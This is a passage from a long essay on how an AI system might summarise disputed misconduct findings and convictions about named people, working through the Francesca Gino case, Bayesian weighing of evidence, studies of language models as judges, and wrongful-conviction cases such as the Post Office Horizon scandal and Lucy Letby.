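| Who a private person is | A shoplifting fine from 26 years ago | Leave it out |
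| What happened in a 1994 crash | The driver's conviction and later rehabilitation | Describe both without the name |
| Whether to borrow from a businessman | A fraud conviction from 20 years ago | Give it, with the date |
| Who a candidate for mayor is | An assault conviction from 12 years ago | Give it, with the date and sentence |

Direct questions about private people are the awkward case. If the landlord asks whether the woman has a criminal record, the assistant can decline to answer. But if it declines only when it has found a record, the refusal reveals that she has one. It should decline in the same words for every private person in her position, and never write that someone has no convictions when it has found one.

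### The resulting summary of the Gino case

None of the four considerations favours leaving out the finding against Gino. She is a public figure, Harvard thought the matter serious enough to revoke her tenure, the second finding is recent, and the alleged misconduct concerns the research that made her well known.

Under this view, the AI would still leave the finding out of answers to unrelated questions, such as where she studied. It would also not name the research assistants, since they are private people and no official body has found against them. In 20 years, if she has left public life, a short answer about her might not need to mention the finding, but an answer about the four papers would have to include it for as long as people cite them.

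Following the rule in *GC and Others*, the summary starts with where things stand now. It drops the blog's original accusations, because the formal findings have overtaken them:

> Francesca Gino is a behavioural scientist. Harvard revoked her tenure at its business school in 2025, after two university committees found against her over research misconduct. She denies the misconduct. In November 2026 a federal judge rejected her remaining claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had falsified data. Parts of the case are still pending.

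## The view that the assistant should weigh the evidence itself

On this view, an assistant that can examine the evidence directly should do so and tell the user how strong that evidence is. People trust a committee because they expect its members to have examined the evidence, and they trust a newspaper because they expect its reporters to have asked someone who has. None of the first four views requires this of an assistant. An assistant can report what Harvard's committees found, follow the newspapers, quote Gino's denial or leave out an old conviction without forming any opinion on who changed the numbers.

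Hardly anyone who asks who Gino is will have time to read both the 1,288-page HBS report and Lessig's exhibit. A capable model can read both and point out where Lessig answers the committee's reasoning and where he only complains about the procedure.

This view also addresses a weakness in the right of reply, under which an assistant gives Gino and Craig Wright a sentence of denial each and cannot indicate whose denial is stronger. And an assistant that examines the evidence might notice a mistaken finding years before a court reverses it.

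### Updating on evidence

The standard method for combining pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule. It uses odds, so a 95% chance that someone is guilty becomes odds of 19 to 1. For each new piece of evidence, you work out how probable it would be if the person were guilty and how probable if they were innocent. You divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

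Suppose a university panel finds that Dr A, an invented researcher, faked some data. Given that finding, there is a 95% chance that Dr A is guilty. Dr A then denies it. If 90% of guilty people and 99% of innocent people would deny such a charge, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. The odds of guilt fall from 19 to 1 to about 17.3 to 1, which lowers the chance of guilt from 95% to about 94.5%.

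Dr A then repeats the denial until there are 100 denials online. An assistant that treated each one as independent evidence would multiply the odds of guilt by 0.91 a hundred times, and so go from near certainty of guilt to a 0.14% chance of it without learning anything. This is a mistake because someone who has denied a charge once will go on denying it, whether guilty or not, so each later denial has a ratio of about 1.

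Now suppose Dr A publishes a log file from the laboratory's server. Others can check the file, and it is ten times more likely to exist if Dr A is innocent than if Dr A is guilty. This divides the odds of guilt by ten, to 1.9 to 1, so the chance of guilt drops from 95% to about 66%. An assistant should therefore look through a new rebuttal for anything checkable that wasn't in the old ones, and ignore the rest however long it is.

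Many repeats fall between pure copies and fresh observations. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives formulas for these cases, using invented sources whose reports are partly correlated. Suppose two reports agree, and each comes from a kind of report that is right 80% of the time. One report alone has a ratio of 4. Two independent reports would have a ratio of 16, but a report and its paraphrase would still have a ratio of 4. If the correlation between the two reports being right is 0.5, the formulas give a ratio of 6.

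At Harvard, for example, the second committee's agreement with the first counts as evidence. But the second committee relied heavily on material that the business school had gathered, so its agreement adds less than a finding from another university with its own investigators would.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes a rough correction for dependent observations by raising each ratio to a power below 1 before multiplying. For 100 copies of one denial, the right power is 1/100, so that together they count as a single denial. For a real collection of blog posts and court filings, somebody has to estimate the power, and there is no obvious way to do it.

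For a real person, most of the other numbers would be guesses too. Nobody has measured how often guilty professors deny misconduct, or how often researchers swap spreadsheet cells by accident. A percentage for Gino would look like a calculation but would mostly reflect the guesses used to produce it.

An assistant can still use the method without producing a percentage. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) writes Bayes' rule with logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum of two terms, the belief held beforehand and the "weight of evidence", which depends only on the new data. An assistant can tell a user that a log file is strong evidence for Dr A, or that a denial is weak evidence, without estimating the first term.

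### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true, which brings the likelihood ratio of their testimony closer to 1. Dr A's denial is weak evidence because nearly everyone in that position would deny the charge. The same claim from a technician with nothing to gain could be much stronger evidence.

An argument that others can check doesn't depend on trust in the speaker. In the exhibit that Byrne printed, Lessig describes an accident that he says could explain most of the changes in the data behind the 2015 paper. Someone selects a block of 8 rows and 9 columns in Excel and drags it down while holding the shift key, and it changes places with the 8 rows below. He says this produces 144 of the 154 changes. The two blocks do contain 144 cells, but they would all change only if every value differed from the one that replaced it.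 Anyone with the file can test this, and Lessig's friendship with Gino can't affect the result.

Lessig's friendship with Gino matters more for the parts of his argument that nobody can test. He says research assistants would probably have merged and sorted the data as his account requires, but no assistant has described doing so. Gino and an Excel expert also worked backwards from the altered file, and they could choose how to sort the rows and order the columns before the swap. The more arrangements they tried, the less surprising it is that one fitted, so an AI assistant weighing the argument would want to know how many they tried.

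A reader can judge some arguments without seeing any documents or trusting the person who makes them. One charge about the 2012 paper was that Gino changed the description of an experiment on whether signing an honesty pledge makes people more honest. In the original description, participants reported their results before they signed. Lessig replies that a pledge signed afterwards couldn't have affected the reports, so the description was probably a mistake and Gino was right to correct it. One member of the first committee dissented on this charge, which also helps his case.

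Accusers and institutions have interests too. The Data Colada professors' reputations depend partly on being right about Gino, and Harvard has been defending itself against her in court. A university may want to protect a famous professor until it makes a finding, and then want to defend that finding. Harvard's business school adopted a new misconduct policy as it began looking into Gino's work. Chavez reported that Judge Joun thought the policy's "circumstances and timing" deserved scrutiny, but the judge also held that they did not prove the school had aimed the policy at her.

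Language models may be too generous to accusers. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed more duty and concern for others to a whistleblower than people did, and less self-interest and intent to harm. A developer who tells an assistant to be wary of interested parties should therefore say explicitly that these include accusers.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested more directly whether models discount biased advice. They used a formula in which speakers care partly about the listener's gain and partly about their own. The listener considers these motives when interpreting a recommendation, so it counts for less if the speaker earns more from it or cares less about the listener.

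In short written scenarios about finance, property and medicine, models without a separate reasoning stage discounted advice much as people do, with a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Wu and colleagues then gave models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The correlation with the formula fell below 0.2, partly because other details in the transcripts distracted the models. Instructions that drew attention to intentions and incentives helped substantially. The pages an assistant retrieves about a disputed finding are much more like the YouTube transcripts than the short scenarios, so developers probably need to give assistants such instructions.

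The same researchers found that models, like people, moved further towards another player's answer when they had secretly seen it than when the player had offered it as advice. This is sensible, because someone who doesn't know you are watching has no reason to mislead you. Documents from before a dispute are valuable for the same reason. A few days before sending the 2012 data file, Gino's lab manager complained by email that participants had filled in their forms in "very strange ways". The manager wrote this years before anyone accused Gino, and it supports Lessig's claim that the file still needed cleaning, although Lessig chose which emails to quote.

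### Stronger kinds of testimony

An interested party's testimony is useful when it goes against their own interest. People seldom say false things that hurt their own side, so such a statement has a likelihood ratio well away from 1. Lessig's exhibit includes the concession that "No one denies there were anomalies" in Gino's data. This is more useful to a summary than all her denials, because the assistant can then report that both sides accept the anomalies and limit the dispute to who caused them and why.

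An expert who contradicts the side that hired them deserves extra weight for the same reason. Harvard's own expert reportedly disagreed with the committee's timeline for the 2020 paper, and this is one of the better points in Gino's favour. An assistant should find the expert's report before relying on this point, because the description so far comes from her side.

Sworn statements are also stronger evidence than unsworn ones, because lying under oath is a crime. Gino's denial on LinkedIn would be somewhat stronger evidence if she repeated it under oath, but someone who stands to lose a career may risk lying anyway. Cross-examination helped expose Wright's lies, so an assistant should give more weight to sworn testimony that an opponent could question.

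### Missing and selected documents

Unlike a judge, an assistant can't order anyone to hand over a document, and this matters for the finding about the 2014 paper. According to Lessig, a new Harvard expert assumed that someone had rigged a virtual coin flip in the study, and the committee relied on that assumption when it concluded that data for 12 participants had changed. Lessig says the flip was fair and that Harvard never asked the programmer for the code. An assistant can only tell the user that the code would probably settle whether the flip was rigged and that neither side seems to have it.

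Other evidence no longer exists. Lessig says Harvard copied some files from Gino's computer at the start but didn't take a full image of the disk until almost two and a half years later. By then the computer had overwritten logs that might have shown whether someone plugged in a USB drive on the day the committee says she altered the 2020 data. Missing evidence usually counts against whoever controlled it and had a motive to lose it. But Lessig himself blames the loss on incompetence, and the logs could have helped either side. Harvard, in turn, accuses Gino of destroying evidence.

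A harder problem is that people choose what to publish. Suppose a log file has a 50% chance of looking favourable if Dr A is innocent and a 5% chance if Dr A is guilty, which gives the ratio of ten in the earlier example. If Dr A searched 20 such files and published one that helped, a guilty Dr A would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and an innocent Dr A would almost certainly have found one. The file then lowers the chance of guilt only from 95% to about 92%, even though it is genuine and anyone can check it.

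The best protection against selective evidence is an opponent with access to the same files. Harvard's lawyers have a strong incentive to point out what Lessig left out, and he has pointed out what the committee left out. The Gino case suits this view fairly well because both sides have put long documents on the public record. When only the accused has published anything, for example because a tribunal gave no public reasons for its ruling, the assistant can't tell what is missing and should mostly stay with the finding.

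*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes the related objection that case documents often don't show whether a witness is believable. This matters less when the dispute is about files, as it mostly is with Gino and was with Wright. But if one person says that another assaulted them when nobody else was there, an assistant has little to weigh, while the panel at least heard both of them answer questions.

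### Tests of models as judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done, even when prompts told it to behave more like a judge.

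University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described further experiments. In cases about which state's or country's law should apply, the models followed the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner still doubted that models would replace judges, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

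An assistant that ignores sympathy would be less likely to be swayed by a moving podcast about the accused. But these experiments gave the models the facts and tested how they applied the law, whereas the question about Gino is what happened to the data.

A mock trial at UNC School of Law in October 2025 came closer to testing that question. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok sat as the jury in a fictional robbery case based on a real one. Law students argued both sides, and the models received the testimony as text. All three voted to acquit because the prosecution hadn't proved that the defendant shared the robbers' intent. In the real case, the judge convicted the defendant, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

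This shows how easily an assistant that weighs evidence could contradict a conviction that survived an appeal. It doesn't establish who was right, because the professor who designed the trial had defended the real case, and the fictional facts may have differed in ways that mattered.

Other tests found weaknesses that would matter here. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models acting as jurors tended to keep their first impressions, and a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt their case. An assistant might therefore judge Gino differently depending on whether it read her website or the committee's report first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for a Polish public appeals body and averaged 72% for factual accuracy but under 40% for legal reasoning. The best ones wrote judgments that could look professional to people without legal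 training. Those models are now well out of date, but users still can't tell from polished writing whether an assistant has weighed the evidence properly.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like an assistant's job in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave four open models 300 real claims, with evidence collected by fact-checkers and some irrelevant passages mixed in. The models had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient.

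The most accurate single model got 186 of the 300 claims right, or 62%. It got only 7 of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence right, and the other three models did worse. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only irrelevant passages, it still gave a verdict on 43 claims. These were small models, much weaker than the ones behind the leading assistants, so their scores are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT or Claude would do today. The poor results on conflicting evidence are still a reason for caution, because disputed findings nearly always involve conflicting evidence.

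A larger model in the same test did worse partly because it was more cautious. One claim said that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model classified the claim as true, and the larger one classified the evidence as insufficient. Because the fact-checkers had marked the claim as true, the researchers had to score the larger model's answer as a mistake. But an assistant should check that the evidence names a man before telling a recruiter that he went to prison.

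The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) already uses an AI arbitrator to decide real disputes. It started with two-party construction cases that need no witnesses, and humans oversee it. Both sides submit their documents to the same process, which an assistant collecting pages from the web can't arrange.

### Skilled advocates

A long, well-written rebuttal might persuade a model for the wrong reasons. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned sides at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would have won about half the time.

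The stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, they won between 63% and over 90%. Some of this advantage is legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a good point that the other missed. But two law graduates who compared the same kind of arguments disagreed with the model judges about which advocate was worst, so the models were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value.

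Making more arguments didn't reliably help. The advocate with more arguments won significantly more often with five of the 20 judges and significantly less often with three. Each submission contained only about four arguments, so the result doesn't show how a 413-page filing would affect the judges. But it does suggest that a developer should worry about a skilful rebuttal at least as much as a long one. Repetition is a separate problem: *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition from low-credibility sources could change which source models preferred.

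Hearing only one side affected some models more than others. When Suttle and Lillis gave a model acting as judge only an argument against its first answer, GPT-5.1 changed its answer less than 20% of the time, while one open model changed it 93% of the time. One set-up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time in this test, but 55% of the time when it saw its own earlier answer followed by a user arguing the other way. So a friend of the accused might get a different verdict just by objecting to the first one. An assistant should change its view of the evidence only if the user brings up something new.

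The order of events also tends to help the accused. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that, when evidence conflicted, models followed the more recent item more consistently than information about which source was reliable. A rebuttal nearly always comes after the finding it attacks. Developers should tell assistants to use dates to find the latest rulings, but not to give an argument more weight because it is newer.

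### One mistake for everyone

A juror who misreads a spreadsheet harms one defendant, but a popular assistant that misreads it may give the same error to everyone who asks about the person. Checking with a second assistant may not catch the error. In the fact-checking test by Pavlíček and colleagues, two larger models from different families were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. *JuryProbe* (2026) likewise warns that a panel of models can amount to far fewer independent votes than it has members.

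Assistants can also disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds that models assigned to the right answer by about 2.7 for the most responsive model and 1.4 for the least. If evidence of Dr A's innocence moved two assistants by those amounts, one would put the chance of guilt at about 87% and the other at 93%.

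Defenders of this view can reply that a wrong formal finding also reaches millions of people if every assistant repeats it. That is true, but the accused can appeal against a formal finding, which they cannot do with a model's opinion of a spreadsheet. If an appeal succeeds, every assistant that follows the outcome is corrected too.

A better reply is that the assistant can give its reasons without giving a verdict. If it writes that someone could also have moved a block of cells deliberately, Gino and the user can both check and challenge that specific point, which they couldn't do if it wrote only that she "probably did it". The assistant can do this for the one or two points that matter most, after stating the formal finding, and can say what evidence would settle them. This means giving up the most ambitious part of the view, that the assistant should decide who is right. That seems worthwhile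 when the dispute is about a named person, because they could lose their job over a false verdict and the tests so far don't show that models are good at handling conflicting evidence.

### The resulting summary of the Gino case

The summary separates what both sides accept from what they dispute. It is the first of the five to tell the user how much Gino's best-known argument proves, which makes it longer. It gives no probability that she is guilty:

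Harvard revoked the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after two university committees found against her over research misconduct. Her side accepts that data in her papers contained anomalies but denies that she falsified anything. For one paper, her defenders say a few accidental spreadsheet errors would reproduce the altered data exactly. If so, the changes could have been accidental or deliberate. For another paper, a committee concluded that she altered 1,066 values. She says forensic experts for both sides disagreed with the committee's timeline, but her side hasn't established where the altered values came from. In November 2026 a federal judge rejected her remaining claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had falsified data.

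## How often formal findings are wrong

An assistant will base most of its summary on what an official body concluded, even if it looks at the evidence itself. How far it should trust that conclusion depends on how often such bodies are wrong. There is a good estimate for death sentences in the United States, but only counts of known mistakes for other convictions. Nobody seems to have a usable rate for civil judgments or misconduct panels.

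### Criminal convictions

Wrongful convictions are hard to count because a court that knew the defendant was innocent would have acquitted, and hardly anyone looks at the case again afterwards. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from plea bargains, usually entered at hearings where no evidence is presented. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate at 0.027%. He divided the known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. This method counts every conviction that nobody re-examined as correct.

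Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* by studying death sentences, the cases that people examine most. Lawyers and judges keep reviewing a conviction while the prisoner might be executed. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of that period.

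That figure is too low, partly because many of the prisoners had arrived on death row only recently. More than a third had also left it for ordinary prison sentences, usually life. Once they no longer faced execution, the search for mistakes mostly stopped, and they were exonerated at about an eighth of the earlier rate.

The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if everyone had stayed on death row, using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical research that accounts for patients who leave a study early. Suppose courts sentence 100 people to death. One is exonerated in the first ten years, and 49 move to life sentences at the end of that decade. One of the remaining 50 is exonerated in the next ten years. Dividing the 2 exonerations by the 100 death sentences gives 2%. The estimator instead multiplies the chances of not being exonerated in each decade, 99% and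 98%, to get about 97%, so the chance of exoneration over 20 years is about 3%.

With the real data, the answer was 4.1% after 21.4 years on death row, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which probably isn't true. Judges who doubt a prisoner's guilt may reduce the sentence, so the share of innocent people was probably higher than average among prisoners moved to life sentences and lower among those executed. When Gross and colleagues assumed that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and that those with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate rose from 4.1% to 4.4%. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the original estimate would fall to 3.7%. The researchers describe 4.1% as a minimum because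 their method counts as guilty any innocent prisoner who is never cleared.

The 4% estimate covers people sentenced to death, so an assistant shouldn't report it as "about 4% of convictions are wrong". Gross and colleagues said they could not generalise to other crimes. The police are under pressure to solve murders and may pursue a murder case on evidence so weak that they would drop a burglary case, so the rate for murder could well be higher. But nobody re-examines most burglary convictions, so nobody can check. The estimate is also an average over everyone on death row, from people caught in the act to people with strong new evidence of innocence. For any one of those prisoners, it is a starting point before the assistant considers the details of the case.

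Counts of exonerations are more useful for showing how convictions go wrong than how often. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) recorded 3,646 in the United States from 1989 to the end of 2024, and the total has since passed 3,750. Of the 147 people it then listed for 2024, 72% had cases involving perjury or a false accusation, and 71% had cases involving official misconduct. They had lost an average of 13.5 years.

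The National Registry of Exonerations had found 97 exonerations for 2025 by April 2026, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to an extract reproduced by Harold Levy (2026), in *National Registry of Exonerations*. The low total doesn't mean courts are improving, because the registry learns of some cases late and each year's total depends heavily on how many old scandals lawyers are working through. In Chicago, for example, a police sergeant and his officers planted drugs and weapons on people, more than 200 of whom have since been cleared.

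Guilty pleas can also be wrong. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested what they were carrying, and the tests then showed that it wasn't an illegal drug.

Europe has less data. *European exonerations* describes a database of 144 wrongful convictions as of May 2026 and notes that the true number is unknown.

Most readers probably trust a finding upheld on appeal more than they should. According to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*, American appeals mostly deal with procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone. Exonerations usually come later, after new evidence. An assistant can treat "upheld on appeal" as good evidence that the trial followed the rules, but usually not as a second judgment on who committed the crime.

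Official correction can also take decades. A Texas jury convicted Kerry Max Cook of murder in 1978, and he spent years on death row. In 1999 he accepted a plea deal that let him go free. Two months later, DNA tests linked material on the victim's underwear to another man, her former lover. The state's highest criminal court declared Cook innocent in 2024. An assistant that waited for a court to clear him would have called him a murderer for 25 years after the DNA tests, and left out the best evidence in the case.

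### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which reported money missing from their branches. Often the software was wrong and no money was missing.

The Post Office brought around 700 of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim and had a strong interest in people believing that Horizon worked. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could hardly do that without Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office held back. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because prosecutors offered to drop the theft charge in return.

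In a 2007 civil case, the High Court also wrongly ruled against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who couldn't afford lawyers and represented himself. The judge decided that the losses were real and ordered him to pay about £26,000, plus £321,000 in costs.

The hundreds of convictions by 2010 were not independent of each other, because each court had relied on the same software and almost none had tested it. Under Bayes' rule, each conviction after the first therefore added little evidence that the courts were right. If anything, so many apparent thieves among people with clean records should have made somebody suspicious of the software.

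Better evidence came from examining Horizon itself. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported two defects that had produced wrong figures at 76 branches. It had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. An assistant that year could therefore have said that investigators had found faults in the software behind the convictions, but not that the convictions were unsafe.

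In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more, because reviewing them individually would have taken years.

An assistant should check whether several findings depend on the same witness, laboratory, database or police officer before counting them as agreement. The findings in the Chicago drug cases also shared a source.

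### Misconduct panels

In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari published a paper with several colleagues, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. Margot O'Toole, a researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, questioned the data. The dispute lasted ten years, and Congress held hearings on it in 1988 and 1989.

In October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the US government body that oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, accused Imanishi-Kari of deliberately falsifying and fabricating results. It recommended barring her from federal research money for ten years. She appealed, and in June 1996 HHS, the health department that ORI belongs to, announced in a notice titled *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* that the appeal panel had decided in her favour. The panel consisted of two members from the department's appeals board and an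 independent scientist.

The case against her relied heavily on Secret Service analysts, who had compared printouts in her notebooks with those in other researchers' notebooks and concluded that some of hers were from the wrong dates. She had no chance to question the analysts during the investigation, but at the appeal her lawyers cross-examined them and O'Toole, and called their own expert. The appeal panel decided that the comparisons were too unreliable to support the charge. It also heard how working scientists actually kept their notes, which made her untidy notebooks look much less suspicious.

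ORI had lost before. In 1993 the same appeals board had rejected its case against the AIDS researcher Mikulas Popovic, and ORI then dropped its case against his more famous colleague Robert Gallo. But two defeats don't establish an error rate, because many accused researchers settle, and the ones who appeal may be those with the best defences. University panels are even harder to study because they often keep their reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many findings anyone has re-examined.

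Federal rules published in 2024 have probably made a reversal like Imanishi-Kari's less likely. Previously, a researcher could ask for a fresh hearing, where ORI had to prove its case before an administrative law judge. Now the judge mainly reviews the existing record and decides whether ORI's findings were reasonable and free of serious mistakes. A finding can pass that test and still be wrong, especially if the mistake lies in evidence that nobody has cross-examined. An assistant should therefore check what kind of review a finding has passed before treating the review as confirmation. The data in Gino's case have had neither kind of outside review.

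### Sham lawsuits and controlled courts

Some court orders result from disputes that never took place. Someone who wants Google to drop a critical web page from its results sues an invented author for libel. The supposed author agrees that the page is false, and a judge signs the unopposed order. The person then sends the order to Google, which isn't necessarily bound by it but will sometimes hide a page that a court has found defamatory.

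Fortune (2016) reported that Eugene Volokh, a law professor, and Paul Levy, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Citizen, had uncovered the scheme. Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, listed suspect lawsuits in seven states, about half of them in Philadelphia and the Baltimore area. The suits targeted pages such as consumer complaints and criticism of a rich Indonesian businessman. Techdirt's *More Shady Libel Lawsuits Resulting In Dubious Delisting Court Orders Uncovered* (2017) described other suits Volokh found as somewhat more legitimate, though they still avoided most of the usual contest between two sides.

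Some people forge court orders. Volokh examined 700 orders that people had sent to Google over four years, and considered close to 200 of them forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious. At least 80 were forgeries, according to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*. These figures are a good guide to what an AI company can expect to receive, but not to court orders in general, because people who want to hide something are especially likely to send one to Google.

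In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, Volokh (2021) wrote that the scale and brazenness of the schemes had surprised him. Someone later tried to get that article removed from Google's results too, by falsely claiming to own its copyright.

An assistant, or the company running it, can defend itself fairly easily. It should look for the case in the court's own records, then check whether the defendant was the page's real author or publisher and whether they contested the claim. The last check matters because a court decision against the publisher carries great weight under the Court of Justice of the European Union's rule on delinking, and an uncontested order against someone unconnected to the page shouldn't count as one. The same applies to an ordinary default judgment, such as the one Craig Wright won against Cobra, although the defendant in that case was real.

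Courts under political control are harder to deal with, because the paperwork is genuine. In July 2013 a Russian court convicted Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician, of embezzling timber from a state company and sentenced him to five years in prison. An appeal court suspended the sentence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that the trial had been unfair and that the Russian courts had punished conduct that looked like ordinary buying and selling.

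As with Horizon, one untested finding supported another, and the court also objected to this. The timber company's former director had made a plea deal and been convicted separately, in fast-track proceedings where Navalny couldn't contest anything. That judgment described a crime the director had committed with Navalny, which made it very hard for the next court to find that there had been no crime.

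Russia's Supreme Court then cancelled the conviction and ordered a new trial, and in February 2017 the trial court convicted him again and gave him the same sentence. An assistant that reported only the latest ruling would end with that second conviction. The assistant needs to give the European ruling in the same sentence. Where an international court has examined the case, this also means the developer doesn't have to keep its own list of countries whose courts it distrusts. Many political prisoners have no such ruling, and for them the assistant has to rely on independent reporting about the trial.

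### Lucy Letby and the outside experts

Lucy Letby, a former nurse, is serving 15 whole-life sentences for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at an English hospital in 2015 and 2016. Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024, and the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal. She says she is innocent.

This resembles many disputes in which an assistant should state the conviction and add a short denial, except that much of the challenge comes from medical specialists. In February 2025 an international panel concluded that natural causes and bad care, not murder, explained the deaths. The Journal's *Lucy Letby* noted that her legal team organised the press conference where the panel announced this. The Independent reported that her barrister delivered the 14-member panel's full findings to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages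 of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and can send a case back to an appeal court.

An assistant should give the panel's conclusions much more weight than the same claims on a website by Letby. The experts gave their reasons, which other doctors can check, and their names, so their reputations suffer if they are wrong. The panel's chair, the neonatologist Shoo Lee, co-wrote a 1989 paper that the prosecution relied on, and he says the prosecution misread it.

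There are also reasons for caution. The panel worked with one side's lawyers, and nobody has yet cross-examined it on its full findings. The Court of Appeal heard from Lee in 2024 and declined to admit his evidence. The 14 experts worked together, so their opinions aren't fully independent. The juries also heard evidence that wasn't medical.

Other official decisions in the case are easy to misread. A public inquiry reported in September 2026, and its chair found a "complete failure" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026). But Chronicle.lu's *Final Lucy Letby Baby Murders Report Due Amid Conviction Questions* (2026) reported that she had said criticism of the convictions was beyond the scope of her work. The inquiry took Letby's guilt as its starting point, so its findings aren't further evidence of her guilt.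 Prosecutors also decided in January 2026 not to charge Letby over other babies, and a review upheld that decision, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Decision not to charge Lucy Letby with further offences upheld*. The decision doesn't weaken the existing convictions, because they concerned different charges.

In early December 2026 Lucy Letby's convictions still stood, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission had not referred them to a court. Its review has been slow partly because material kept arriving. According to the commission's *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026), the defence files that the commission asked about in February 2025 arrived in December 2025, and more expert reports followed in January 2026.

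In July the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal investigation in August. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reported that the police investigation is understood to concern an email by a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. In November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review over another prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose material, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026).

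A short answer could read:

> Lucy Letby is a former nurse convicted of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at an English hospital. She says she is innocent. A panel of medical specialists working with her lawyers disputes the evidence, and the body that investigates miscarriages of justice is reviewing her convictions, which still stand.

An assistant following the graded list of findings could write "murdered seven babies". "Convicted of murdering seven babies" is no less accurate and will need less correction if a court overturns the verdicts.

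### Signs that a finding may be weak

The cases above suggest four signs an assistant could check without deciding who is right. Each sign is common in a weak form, but a strong form should change the summary.

| Sign | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| A pending challenge | The person has applied for an appeal or review | A court has agreed to hear the appeal, or a review body has referred the case |
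| New evidence | A supporter reinterprets the old evidence | Someone with no stake has produced or checked evidence that the original body never saw |
| No chance to answer | The person knew of the case and chose not to defend it | The person couldn't see or question the main evidence, or never heard of the case |
| A stake in the result | An institution judged its own employee | The accuser controlled the evidence, or a government controlled the court |

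The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists 1,841 applications and 45 referrals for the year. Appeal courts decided 28 referred cases that year and allowed 22 of the appeals, or 79%. Some of these concerned only the length of a sentence, so 79% isn't the share of referred people who were wrongly convicted. Still, a referral is a strong sign that a conviction or sentence was wrong, while an application alone is a very weak one. Letby's case is somewhere between, since the commission has gone as far as ordering a police inquiry.

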